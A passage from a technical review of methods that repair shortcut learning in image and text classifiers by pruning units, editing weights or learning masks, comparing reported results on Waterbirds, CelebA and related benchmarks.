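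Neither paper tests EGEM or PCA-EGEM, and the methods suit different situations. CFKD still works when the artifact appears in only one class, so that there are no tagged cats. But its generator has to learn what a tag looks like, and in Delzer and Bender's experiments it learned from the same images as the flawed classifier. The user in Linhardt and colleagues' example has no tagged images of any class, so a generator trained only on that user's images would probably never draw a tag.

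## Tests on background, attribute and text shortcuts

Researchers mostly use worst-group accuracy to judge repairs for background and attribute shortcuts, because the images have no clean version for comparison. Every photograph of a bird has a background, and every portrait used to predict hair colour shows a person of some gender. Most photographs have no watermark, by contrast, so researchers can compare images with and without one.

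### Cutting units and fitting a new last layer

Darbinyan and colleagues scored each unit in the last hidden layer by how much more it depends on the bird than on the background. They kept only the highest-scoring units and fitted a new linear classifier to them. The networks had never been trained on Waterbirds, so only this classifier could learn to associate water with waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy with all units, with the kept units, and with the best-scoring random mixtures of units from their rotation test.

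| Network | Units kept | All units | Kept units | Rotated mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 (4.9% of the layer) | 60.2% | 67.7% | 55.8% (300 mixtures) |
| RegNetY | 350 (4.7%) | 83.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 100 (13%) | 88.5% | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 700 (about 90%) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 89.2% |

For ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy improved only when 260 or fewer units remained, which meant removing at least 87% of the layer. Removing the few hundred units that depend most on the background was not enough, presumably because the remaining units still carried enough background information for the new classifier to use.

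The two ResNet-50 results in the last columns are not directly comparable because one uses 100 units and the other 300 mixtures. The full curves are better evidence, and they show that the mixtures did clearly worse at sizes up to 250. On RegNetY, where the number of mixtures equals the number of units, the mixtures still achieved nearly half of the gain. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the classifier to fewer inputs, although the results vary by one or two points between repeated runs. Fewer inputs alone did not help ResNet-50, whose worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3% when Darbinyan and colleagues reduced its activations to their 20 largest principal components.

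This score requires a mask of the bird in every training image. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to label background units without masks or a fixed list of concepts. A captioning model describes the images that most activate a unit, along with crops of the regions where the unit is active. A language model then condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions, and an image generator makes ten images of each. The unit's response to these images helps select the final description.

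The generated pictures are meant to distinguish a unit that detects a concept from one that detects something that often appears with it. But an image generator prompted for a duck will probably draw water too, so a water unit could respond strongly to the duck pictures. Prompting for ducks on grass would be a better test for someone who wants to prune the water unit.

*NeuronTune* describes a method that requires neither masks nor descriptions, because it looks for units that are more active when the network makes mistakes. For each unit and each class, the score is

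δ = median activation on misclassified images of the class − median activation on correctly classified ones

The method zeroes every unit with a positive score for at least one class. Most misclassified waterbirds are on land, so a unit that responds to land has a positive score for waterbirds. The method then refits the last layer on batches with equal numbers of images from each class.

*NeuronTune* uses held-out validation images to choose the units, which helps because a shortcut causes few mistakes on the training images. Choosing them on the training images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.2% to 78.0%. The method doesn't need group labels, but the Waterbirds validation set makes its task easier, since half of each class appears on the wrong background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. This is a harder test because only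 6% of the blond people in the validation set are men.

The rule can also remove units that detect core features. Suppose a unit detects webbed feet, and its median activation is 1.0 on correctly classified waterbirds and 0.8 on misclassified ones, so its score for waterbirds is negative. Landbirds that the network mistakes for waterbirds probably activate it slightly more than other landbirds do, say 0.2 compared with 0.1. Its score for landbirds is then positive, so the method zeroes it for both classes. The paper argues that in a well-defined task, a unit affected by a spurious feature for one class can't be a core contributor to another. Singla and colleagues' mountain unit is a counterexample, because it is spurious for the ibex but core for volcanoes.

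### Gender, negation and mentions of identity

*NeuronTune* includes a control that many studies lack, the same retraining with no units zeroed. It reports this comparison for two image datasets and two text datasets, using the language model BERT for the text. In MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the training pairs with a negation, 76% are contradictions, so a classifier can use words such as "not" as a shortcut. In CivilComments, the classifier must recognise toxic comments. About 16% of the training comments that mention a demographic group are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

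| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Retraining only, training data | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Zeroing and retraining, training data | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Zeroing and retraining, half of validation data | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

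Zeroing units adds 8.7 to 29.2 points to the result of retraining alone on the first three datasets, but only 0.9 on CivilComments. Toxic comments make up 11% of the CivilComments training set, so balancing the classes probably corrects most of the problem without pruning.

The last row shows the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which uses half of the validation images and their group labels. *NeuronTune* does about as well with the same amount of validation data and no group labels. On these datasets, zeroing units therefore offers little over last-layer retraining when group labels are available, and its main advantage is that it doesn't need them.

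How much zeroing helps also depends on the images used for retraining. When retrained on half of the CelebA validation set, the network reaches 73.0% without zeroing and 87.3% with it. This gain of 14.3 points is about half the gain with the training images. The paper has no control that zeroes the same number of random units, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right ones.

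In the same experiment, multiplying the flagged units' activations by a factor between 0.2 and 0.8 gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% to 73.1%, no better than leaving them unchanged. This is probably because retraining can undo the scaling. If pruning multiplies a unit's activation by 0.2, a weight five times as large restores its full contribution to the logit. Soft pruning, as in Linhardt and colleagues' method, makes more sense when the later weights stay fixed.

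*NeuronTune* also presents a theorem about a simplified linear network. Let p be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, training gives the core feature a weight of about 2 − 2p and the spurious feature a weight of about 2p − 1. With p = 0.95, the weights are about 0.1 and 0.9. According to the theorem, zeroing and retraining leave the spurious weight at 0.9 and raise the core weight to about the same value. The two features then cancel when they disagree, whereas before, the spurious feature determined the prediction.

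The theorem assumes that every unit responds about equally to the two features. But then any weighted sum of the units would also respond about equally to them, including the original output, which had weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem is therefore weak support for the method, and the comparison with retraining alone is much better evidence.

### Cuts without retraining

The effect of pruning is easier to interpret when nothing is retrained. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) zeroed one to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. In one version of the experiment, these were the channels with the largest weights in the whole network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two groups that are rare in training.

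| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Waterbirds on land, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Training accuracy on the two common groups changed by at most one point. You et al. conclude that a few channels store memorised examples from the rare groups, because training accuracy changes much more than test accuracy. On CelebA, zeroing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points on the rare group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points on the other three groups.

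The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.7 points is six images. The original network classified only 47.8% of the training images of landbirds on water correctly, so it can't have memorised most of that group. Another possible explanation for the effects is that the network's predictions are less confident on rare groups, so almost any disturbance changes more of them. You et al. also reset the selected channels to random values and added noise to them, with similar but sometimes much smaller effects. Disturbing other channels by the same amount would test this explanation more directly.

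Removing these channels doesn't repair the classifier, even if the memorisation account is correct. It generally lowers training accuracy on the groups a repair is supposed to help and barely changes test accuracy. The finding that one to three channels affect a rare group's training accuracy is therefore little evidence of how many channels carry the background shortcut.

Pruning a much larger share of one layer worked better in a test on deepfakes, which are faces that software has altered or created. A detector trained on a few forgery methods may learn the traces those methods leave and miss fakes made by others. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for units that respond to these traces and also influence the detector's decision.

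They first train a linear classifier to tell forgery methods apart from the detector's final features, and take the main direction that it uses. They give each unit a *method score* for how strongly its weights align with this direction, and a *decision score* for how closely they align with the direction that separates real from fake:

decision score = |wᵢ · n| / (‖wᵢ‖ · ‖n‖)

Here wᵢ is the unit's weight vector and n is the direction that separates real from fake. The pruning step silences units that have an above-median decision score and rank among the highest on the method score. The best cut-off for the method score was the top quarter to the top half. The step therefore silences at most a quarter to a half of the units in one late convolutional layer, and probably fewer, since each unit must meet both conditions. It leaves the detector's weights unchanged. Zeroing the units worked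 better than scaling them down.

The table gives the AUC for detectors trained only on face reenactment, in which software transfers one person's expressions to another's face. The tests use two other kinds of forgery.

| Network | Fully synthetic faces, before | After | Edited faces, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.377 | 0.907 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.677 | 0.700 | 0.403 | 0.406 |
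| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.599 | 0.627 | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| CLIP | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.671 | 0.687 |

Only Xception, a convolutional network, made large gains. Before pruning, its AUC on edited faces was below 0.5, so it usually rated a real face as more likely to be fake than an edited one. When Xception was trained on either of two other kinds of forgery instead, the same pruning raised its average AUC by 0.001 or less.

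Wang and colleagues report how different cut-offs perform on the test with synthetic faces. If they also used that test to choose the final cut-off, the rise from 0.677 to 0.837 probably overstates the improvement, but the larger gain on edited faces comes from a separate test.

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the shortcut during training by weakening updates along the directions that distinguish forgery methods. On edited faces, this raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.403 to 0.605, far more than silencing units did. On Xception, silencing units did better, with an AUC of 0.907 compared with 0.674 for the training method. Combining the two gave Xception an AUC of only 0.764, and they suggest that the two methods together suppress too much.

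### Re-encoding the layer or changing one weight

The low scores for DINOv2 in the unit-selection experiment do not mean that its features for birds and backgrounds are inseparable. Darbinyan and colleagues also trained a linear re-encoding, which turns a layer's activations into new features that are weighted sums of the old ones. It has three parts: one for the type of bird, one for the background and one for everything else. Training minimises

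error in predicting the bird from part 1 + error in predicting the background from part 2 + 10 · reconstruction error + 50 · dependence between parts 1 and 2

The reconstruction error measures how well the three parts together reproduce the original activations. Darbinyan and colleagues repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size, so their method needs group labels but not masks. They then fitted a new classifier to the bird part alone, or to its 20 largest principal components.

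| Network | All original units | Bird part, 20 components | Classifier trained on balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The last column is the paper's estimate of the best result a linear classifier of this kind can achieve, obtained by training on part of the test set, where backgrounds are balanced. For ResNet-50 and DINOv2, the re-encoding comes close to that estimate.

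A linear classifier on a linear re-encoding is still a weighted sum of the original units, so ResNet-50's activations already contained the information needed to reach 81.7%. Selecting whole units by their score reached only 67.7%. Part of the difference may come from the group labels and the rebalanced images. Darbinyan and colleagues don't report how well an ordinary linear classifier does when trained on the same rebalanced images, which would show how much of the difference comes from the training data rather than the re-encoding.

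Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) make a much smaller change in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, editing one weight per class in the last layer. To find the weight, they copy the network and train a new last layer on the copy to recognise the spurious feature, such as water or land. They then look for the connection that matters most for recognising that feature and as little as possible for anything else. They score each connection by combining its activations and gradients on images with the feature, adjusting for how both are spread across classes.

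They return to the original network and replace the corresponding weight w with

w′ = −(‖w‖² − w² + 1) / w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights to that class. They usually make only part of this change, setting the weight to r·w′ + (1 − r)·w with r between 0 and 1. No other weight in the original network changes.

The new weight can be a large negative number. If w is 0.1 and ‖w‖² is 2, w′ is −29.9, and even with r = 0.13 it is −3.8. Zeroing the weight would remove the unit's contribution with a change of only 0.1. If the unit responds to water, the edit makes it sharply lower the waterbird logit whenever water appears, which can offset the support for "waterbird" from many other water units.

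| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| One weight changed per class | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

In the MetaShift test, the training images show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bicycles, while the test images show both animals with shelves. Changing one weight gave better results than last-layer retraining on two of the three datasets. But the best value of r varied widely, and was 13 on Waterbirds and 65 on CelebA, apparently as percentages. A larger value makes a different group the worst-performing one.

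Hakemi and colleagues list the method as needing no group annotations, but their procedure for choosing r compares accuracy across groups, so in practice it needs at least some images with group labels. On CelebA, they also trained the copy's last layer on 202,599 images, the size of the whole dataset, including the test set. They use the copy only to select the weight, so the effect on the result is probably small.

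The method also works less well when classes share features. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd digits from even ones, then tried to make it fail on one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, which they attribute to 8 having all the high-level features of 3. A background that shares colours or textures with the bird could cause the same problem.

You and colleagues also use pruning, but their finished network keeps all its units. They zero 0.01% of the units in a copy of the network, then fine-tune the full network to match the copy's features and predict the labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, but much of the gain depends on the training procedure. With a different loss function for the labels, worst-group accuracy reached only 71.3%, and after 10 passes through the data instead of 20, it was 55.0%, below the original.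 Their comparisons of pruning fractions start at 0.01% and don't include zero, so they don't show whether pruning was needed.

### Why the number of units varies so much

On Waterbirds, the interventions on ResNet-50 that improve worst-group accuracy range from changing one weight per class to discarding 95% of the last hidden layer. The spurious feature, architecture and layer are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Hakemi and colleagues' network was trained on Waterbirds and Darbinyan and colleagues' was not, but the type of intervention probably matters more than this difference in training.

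Suppose 100 units each add 0.02 to the waterbird logit when there is water in the image, giving waterbirds an advantage of 2.0. The number of units someone has to change then depends on what they do to them:

| Intervention | Advantage due to water |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Zero 50 units | 1.0 |
| Zero 50 units, then refit on images where water still predicts the label | up to 2.0 |
| Zero all 100 units | 0 |
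| Change one unit's weight so that it subtracts 1.98 | 0 |

Zeroing half of the units halves the advantage, but retraining the classifier can then double the weights of the remaining 50 and restore the shortcut completely. This may be why Darbinyan and colleagues had to discard so much of the layer before they saw any gain. The single weight in the last row cancels the effect of the other 99 units without removing them, so that result is not evidence that one unit carried the shortcut.

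Results also depend on the network and its training data, even when the intervention and the scoring rule stay the same. Darbinyan and colleagues' selection helped ResNet-50 and RegNetY but not DINOv2. Wang and colleagues' cut helped Xception far more than ResNet-50, but it barely helped Xception when the network had been trained on other forgeries. The number of units cut in one classifier is therefore a poor guide to how many to cut in another, even for the same spurious feature.

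The effect of the choice of layer is harder to judge because most of these experiments change only the last hidden layer or one close to it. You et al. did test every convolutional layer of ResNet-50, zeroing three channels at a time. In many layers, including early ones, this changed training accuracy more on the rare groups than on the common ones. But they were looking for units that support the rare groups, so the result doesn't show where in the network a background shortcut could be removed by pruning the fewest units.

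## Learned masks that search for a subnetwork without the shortcut

The repairs described so far mostly score units one at a time and cut those with the highest scores. An optimizer can instead choose all the cuts together by learning a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. The weights with a 1 form a *subnetwork*. ANP does something similar for the units of backdoored networks. The methods in this section mask individual weights, so they can cut the connection between two units without affecting either unit's other connections.

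### Training a yes-or-no mask

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so nobody can try every mask. Gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones directly either, because it works by small changes and a mask entry can only jump. The three methods below all use a solution from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). The network's weights stay frozen, and each weight wᵢ gets an adjustable number πᵢ. At each training step, the method draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

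sᵢ = σ( (πᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a small τ pushes sᵢ close to 0 or 1. The mask entry mᵢ is 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The network runs with the weights mᵢ·wᵢ, but to compute gradients, the method treats mᵢ as equal to sᵢ, which changes smoothly with πᵢ.

The random term means that a weight is present with probability σ(πᵢ). Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, start every πᵢ at 0.9, so each weight is present in about 71% of the first draws. They adjust the πᵢ to minimise

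classification loss + α·(π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ)

The second term pushes every πᵢ down at the same rate, so a weight survives only if removing it would raise the loss enough to outweigh that term. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses a variant without random draws, in which a smooth mask gradually becomes binary.

This loss does not distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. Suppose the bird's shape gives the correct class a lead of 1 in the logits, and the background adds 3 on most training images. With two classes, the usual classification loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)), which is 0.31 with the shape alone and 0.02 with both. Training therefore favors keeping the weights that carry the background. Finding a subnetwork without the shortcut requires images on which the shortcut fails or an additional loss term.

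### Oracle masks in a biased network

In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) used images on which the shortcut fails. They paired each of the ten MNIST digits with a colour. In one part of the training data, every image showed its digit in the paired colour. In another part, 90% of images did, and the rest had random colours. After ordinary training, the network recognised only 58.0% of randomly coloured digits.

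They then froze this network and learned a mask on half of the randomly coloured test images, using the digit labels. The masked network recognised digits in the other half with high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call such a mask an *oracle* because the search uses information about the test images. They also learned a mask for recognising colour in the same network. In the first layer, this mask used a wider range of weights than the digit mask.

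Their practical method, *modular risk minimization* (MRM), trains the full network, searches for a mask using the training data instead of the test images, then resets the kept weights to their values before training and retrains them. This follows the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full one when trained alone from the same starting values. Zhang and colleagues report that both MRM and retrained oracle subnetworks beat the full network on coloured digits. Because the weights are relearned, this gain shows that the subnetwork's structure is good for learning, but not that the trained network already contained a part that didn't rely on colour.

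### Giving more weight to the exceptions

In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022), Park, Lee and colleagues ran MRM on their own datasets and found almost no benefit. They argue that a mask search needs enough *exceptions*, meaning training images on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

They support this with a theorem about a linear classifier with one core feature, which always matches the label, and D spurious features, each of which matches it with probability p. Let q₀ be the probability of keeping the core weight, qᵢ the probability of keeping spurious weight i, and rᵢ the ratio of that weight to the core weight. The training error is then at most

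2·exp( −2·(q₀ + (2p − 1)·Σ rᵢqᵢ)² / (4·Σ rᵢ² + 1) )

On test images where the spurious features are random, p is 0.5 and the term with the qᵢ disappears. Keeping spurious weights therefore lowers the limit on the training error but not on the test error. A second theorem shows that adding exceptions to the training data closes this gap.

But these are upper limits, and they can be far from the true errors. With ten spurious features, p = 0.95 and every rᵢ = 0.5, the limit is 0.008 for a mask that keeps everything and 1.67 for one that keeps only the core weight, even though the second mask makes no errors. The classification loss in the bird example is a better reason to expect an ordinary search to keep the shortcut.

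Park and colleagues' method, *debiased contrastive weight pruning* (DCWP), has to find the exceptions without group labels. It first trains a helper network with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the probability the helper gives to the correct class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this one gives more weight to images that are already easy, so the helper depends even more on the shortcut. DCWP treats the training images that the helper gets wrong as exceptions. It then trains the main network as usual, freezes it, and learns a mask that minimises

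λ₁·loss on exceptions + loss on other images + λ₂·alignment loss + λ₃·Σ|πᵢ|

The alignment loss is lower when images of the same class have similar activations in the last hidden layer, whether or not they are exceptions. After pruning, DCWP fine-tunes the remaining weights from their trained values, using the same losses except for the sparsity term.

The table gives accuracy on test images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. For the face portraits, it gives accuracy on the exceptions alone.

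| Dataset (share of exceptions in training) | Ordinary training | MRM | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (0.5%) | 62.4% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Coloured MNIST (5%) | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.5%) | 22.0% | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (5%) | 45.7% | 47.0% | 56.2% |
| Face portraits (0.5%) | 52.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

Much of DCWP's gain comes from retraining with more weight on the exceptions, which doesn't require a mask. Park and colleagues tested this by running the fine-tuning on the full network:

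| Treatment | Coloured MNIST, 1% exceptions | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.1% | 47.0% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.3% | 67.9% | 95.9% |
| Mask, then fine-tuning | 88.0% | 79.3% | 94.5% |

The baseline on coloured digits is low because this test deliberately used a weaker optimizer. The mask accounts for 8.7 of the 44.9 points gained on the digits and 11.4 of the 32.3 points gained on the worst group in CelebA. Learning a mask with the exceptions upweighted but then retraining with the ordinary loss gave an accuracy of only 50.3% on the digits.

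The structure of the subnetwork explains only part of the result, because the trained values of the weights also mattered. Resetting the kept weights to their starting values and retraining them, as in MRM, worked better than ordinary training but not as well as fine-tuning.

DCWP depends on the helper making mistakes. Le and colleagues point out that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes too few, so they had to use earlier versions of their network to find exceptions. In their tests, DCWP raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 49.7% to 73.2% but lowered it on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 66.4%.

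### Breaking up clusters

Le and colleagues, who also reproduced last-layer retraining, propose PruSC, which looks for exceptions to the shortcut in the network's activations rather than in its mistakes. They sort the training images into eight clusters by their activations in the last hidden layer. They reason that if a network relies on gender to predict hair colour, images of blond women and blond men should form different clusters. They therefore treat clusters within a class as signs of spurious features.

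Their evidence for this comes from CelebA. When they assigned each of the eight clusters its most common gender, 97.3% of images matched, compared with 97.0% for hair colour. But gender and hair colour are so closely linked in their training set that these figures can't show which one shaped the clusters. The set's 74,560 images include only 1,102 blond men and 1,558 women without blond hair, so sorting the images perfectly by hair colour would also sort 96.4% of them correctly by gender.

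PruSC next selects about a tenth of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. A cluster is *dominated* by a class if at least 90% of its images belong to that class. PruSC takes every image in a cluster dominated by another class, such as a blond man among dark-haired men, and draws the rest evenly from the other clusters.

It then learns a mask on these images, adding a *contrastive loss* to the classification loss and the sparsity penalty. For each image x, the *positives* are images of the same class from other clusters, and the *negatives* are images from the same cluster, whatever their class. If z is the activation vector of x in the last hidden layer, the loss is

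− Σ over positives z⁺ of log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

where the sums in the denominator cover all positives and all negatives. With one of each and τ = 0.5, suppose a blond man has a similarity z·z⁺ of 0.2 to a blond woman and z·z⁻ of 0.9 to a dark-haired man. The loss is 1.62. If a different mask makes both similarities 0.6, the loss falls to 0.69. The search therefore favours weights that bring members of a class together across clusters.

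Finally, PruSC removes the masked weights, which make up around half of the network. It then fine-tunes the rest on the selected images for two to five passes, using only the classification loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | CelebA | Skin lesions | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.7% (90.1%) | 34.4% (86.9%) | 74.9% (91.5%) |
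| Last-layer retraining on PruSC's images | 67.7% (84.9%) | 48.8% (74.1%) | 75.5% (91.0%) |
| PruSC | 89.7% (91.0%) | 75.1% (86.1%) | 82.5% (89.4%) |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 88.3% (91.3%) | 77.7% (87.4%) | 91.5% (93.7%) |

PruSC performs almost as well as last-layer retraining with group labels on two of the three datasets, although it uses no group labels. The skin-lesion result is notable because the training set contains no malignant lesions with a coloured patch. PruSC also does much better on this dataset than last-layer retraining on the same images, so balancing the two classes can't explain the whole gain.

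Choosing what share of weights to remove without group labels is harder than these results suggest, because average accuracy gives little guidance. On CelebA, average accuracy hardly changed until Le and colleagues had removed about 70% of the weights, but worst-group accuracy varied considerably and was highest when they removed 40% to 50%.

### Was the subnetwork already there?

Le and colleagues conclude that a trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features. But learning a mask can create a new function as well as find an existing one. Suppose the same signal reaches a unit by four routes, with random weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.2. An optimizer can bring the total weight to within 0.1 of any value between −0.9 and 1.3 just by choosing which routes to keep.

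*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports masks that give untrained networks better accuracy than chance. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes theorems showing that a large enough network with random weights contains an untrained subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network. The random network has not learned the task, even though it contains an accurate subnetwork. PruSC has similar freedom in choosing a mask on CelebA, where it sets about 11 million mask entries in a ResNet-18 using roughly 7,500 images.

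The most direct test is to apply the mask and leave the weights alone. Le and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CelebA, along with several other comparisons:

| Mask search | Fine-tuning on the selected images | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50.2% | 89.4% |
| With contrastive loss | None | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| None | Whole network | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| None | Last layer | 79.5% | 83.8% |
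| Without contrastive loss | Whole subnetwork | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| With contrastive loss (PruSC) | Whole subnetwork | 89.6% | 90.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the subnetwork did slightly worse on blond men than the full network. This is evidence against the claim that a shortcut-free subnetwork could be extracted without further training. The test may be a little unfair, because removing half of the weights changes the scale of the activations, while batch normalization still uses averages measured on the full network. Lepori and colleagues replaced batch normalization in their networks for this reason. But average accuracy didn't fall, so removing the weights apparently left both the network and its shortcut working.

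The mask still made a large difference to the result of fine-tuning. With the same images and the same number of passes, PruSC's subnetwork reached 89.6% and the full network 78.9%. A subnetwork found without the contrastive loss reached only 41.8%, so having fewer weights is not enough. The 41.8% is hard to explain, since the selected images are supposed to be balanced and fine-tuning on them raised the full network by almost 30 points. The search without the contrastive loss may have removed weights the network needed to recognise blond hair on men.

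Even the comparison with the full network isn't quite equal, because the mask search is itself a round of training on the selected images, and the full network did not get one. A fairer control would spend the same number of passes on fine-tuning the full network. Two others would help to separate finding from training:

- A random mask that removes the same share of each layer, followed by the same fine-tuning, would show how much the choice of weights matters. In a toy example with two-dimensional data, Le and colleagues found that training and testing with a random half of the weights already made a network less dependent on the shortcut.
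- The same mask search on an untrained network would show how much accuracy the search can create by itself. If it did nearly as well as a search on the trained network, the trained weights would deserve little of the credit.

Park and colleagues' ablation on coloured digits and Le and colleagues' on CelebA include neither of these. Park and colleagues do offer some evidence that the search finds a subnetwork already present in the trained network. They plotted the activations of test images after masking but before fine-tuning, and the images were grouped by digit, whereas colour had strongly affected the grouping before masking. Zhang and colleagues' oracle mask is stronger evidence, since it worked on new images without any change to the weights. But its search used digits in random colours, and a search on such images might also find a mask that lets an untrained network recognise digits.

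Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown, by fitting only a new last layer, that a trained network can hold good information about core features. Masks would add to this result if they showed that separate weights carry the core feature and the shortcut. One way to test this is to invert the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else. If the subnetwork handles only one function, removing it should damage that function and leave the others intact.

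Lepori and colleagues used this test on image and text networks. For text, they trained BERT-Small, a version of BERT with four hidden layers, to pick out the one sentence in four that broke a rule such as "singular subject and singular verb", then learned a mask for one half of the rule. The subnetwork generally did better on the half it was trained for, and the network without it did better on the other half. The separation was clear for some combinations of network and task but mixed for others, and was more consistent in pretrained language models.

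This is not a test of debiasing, because neither half of the rule was spurious. The same procedure could be used on the MultiNLI classifier that relies on negation, by learning a mask for detecting words such as "not", inverting it, and checking whether the classifier still recognised contradictions that contain no negation. If it did, that would be better evidence that the shortcut can be removed than a rise in worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning.

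*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) uses learned masks to look for subnetworks that handle individual tasks in a network trained on several, and describes earlier evidence for this kind of division as mixed. A mask found by such a search is unlikely to be the only one possible. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) found a different successful subnetwork in each training run, even when the starting weights were the same. Those subnetworks were chosen for overall accuracy, but if PruSC's masks vary in the same way, a weight it removes may have had nothing to do with the shortcut.

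### Which feature did the mask remove?

Someone who prunes a unit can look at the images that activate it and judge whether it responds to tags or to horses, but no one can inspect one by one the roughly 6 million weights that a PruSC mask removes from ResNet-18. The clusters don't identify the feature either. They could reflect gender, make-up or a beard, or a real difference within the class, such as ducks and gulls among waterbirds. The contrastive loss would penalize clusters based on real differences too.

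PruSC appears to do more than remove gender from the hair classifier. When Le and colleagues replaced the clusters with true gender labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.6% to 84.8%. If the benefit came only from making the network ignore gender, the true labels should have helped.

Checking what had changed required the labels that the method is meant to do without. When the results were split by gender, the repair looked successful. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 91.2% on blond men and from 78.5% to 90.5% on women without blond hair, and fell from 98.9% to about 90% on the two groups that the shortcut had favoured. Splitting the results by age showed a loss that was not visible in the average accuracy. Accuracy on older people without blond hair fell from 90.9% to 81.4%, perhaps because the subnetwork more often mistook grey hair for blond.

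## Why a unit is an imprecise place to cut

Many of the cuts described so far left part of a shortcut in place and also damaged something else. Both effects follow from the way a layer stores features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a layer's activations as a sum to which each feature in the input adds its own pattern across the units:

a = x₁·d₁ + x₂·d₂ + x₃·d₃ + …

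Here a is the list of all the units' activations, xᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the feature's *direction*, a list with one entry per unit. A tag with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a strength of 1 adds 0.8 to the first unit's activation and 0.6 to the second's. A later layer can measure the tag by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the tag's direction and adding up the products, which gives the tag's *reading*. The reading equals the feature's strength if no other feature interferes and the squares of the direction's entries add up to 1, as they do here.

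Zeroing unit k deletes entry k from every direction at once. The share of feature i's reading that survives is

1 − dᵢₖ²

and the reading that feature i produces along the direction of another feature j changes by −dᵢₖ·dⱼₖ.

### A layer with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, with the spurious feature along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the core feature along (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so changing one feature does not change the activation measured along the other's direction. Activations are measured as differences from each unit's average, so they can be negative, and zeroing a unit fixes it at its average. Unit 1 responds more strongly to the spurious feature than unit 2 does, so ranking units by contrast would select it for pruning.

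| Features in the image | Activations after zeroing unit 1 | Spurious reading | Core reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious only | 0 and 0.6 | 0.36 (was 1) | −0.48 (was 0) |
| Core only | 0 and −0.8 | −0.48 (was 0) | 0.64 (was 1) |
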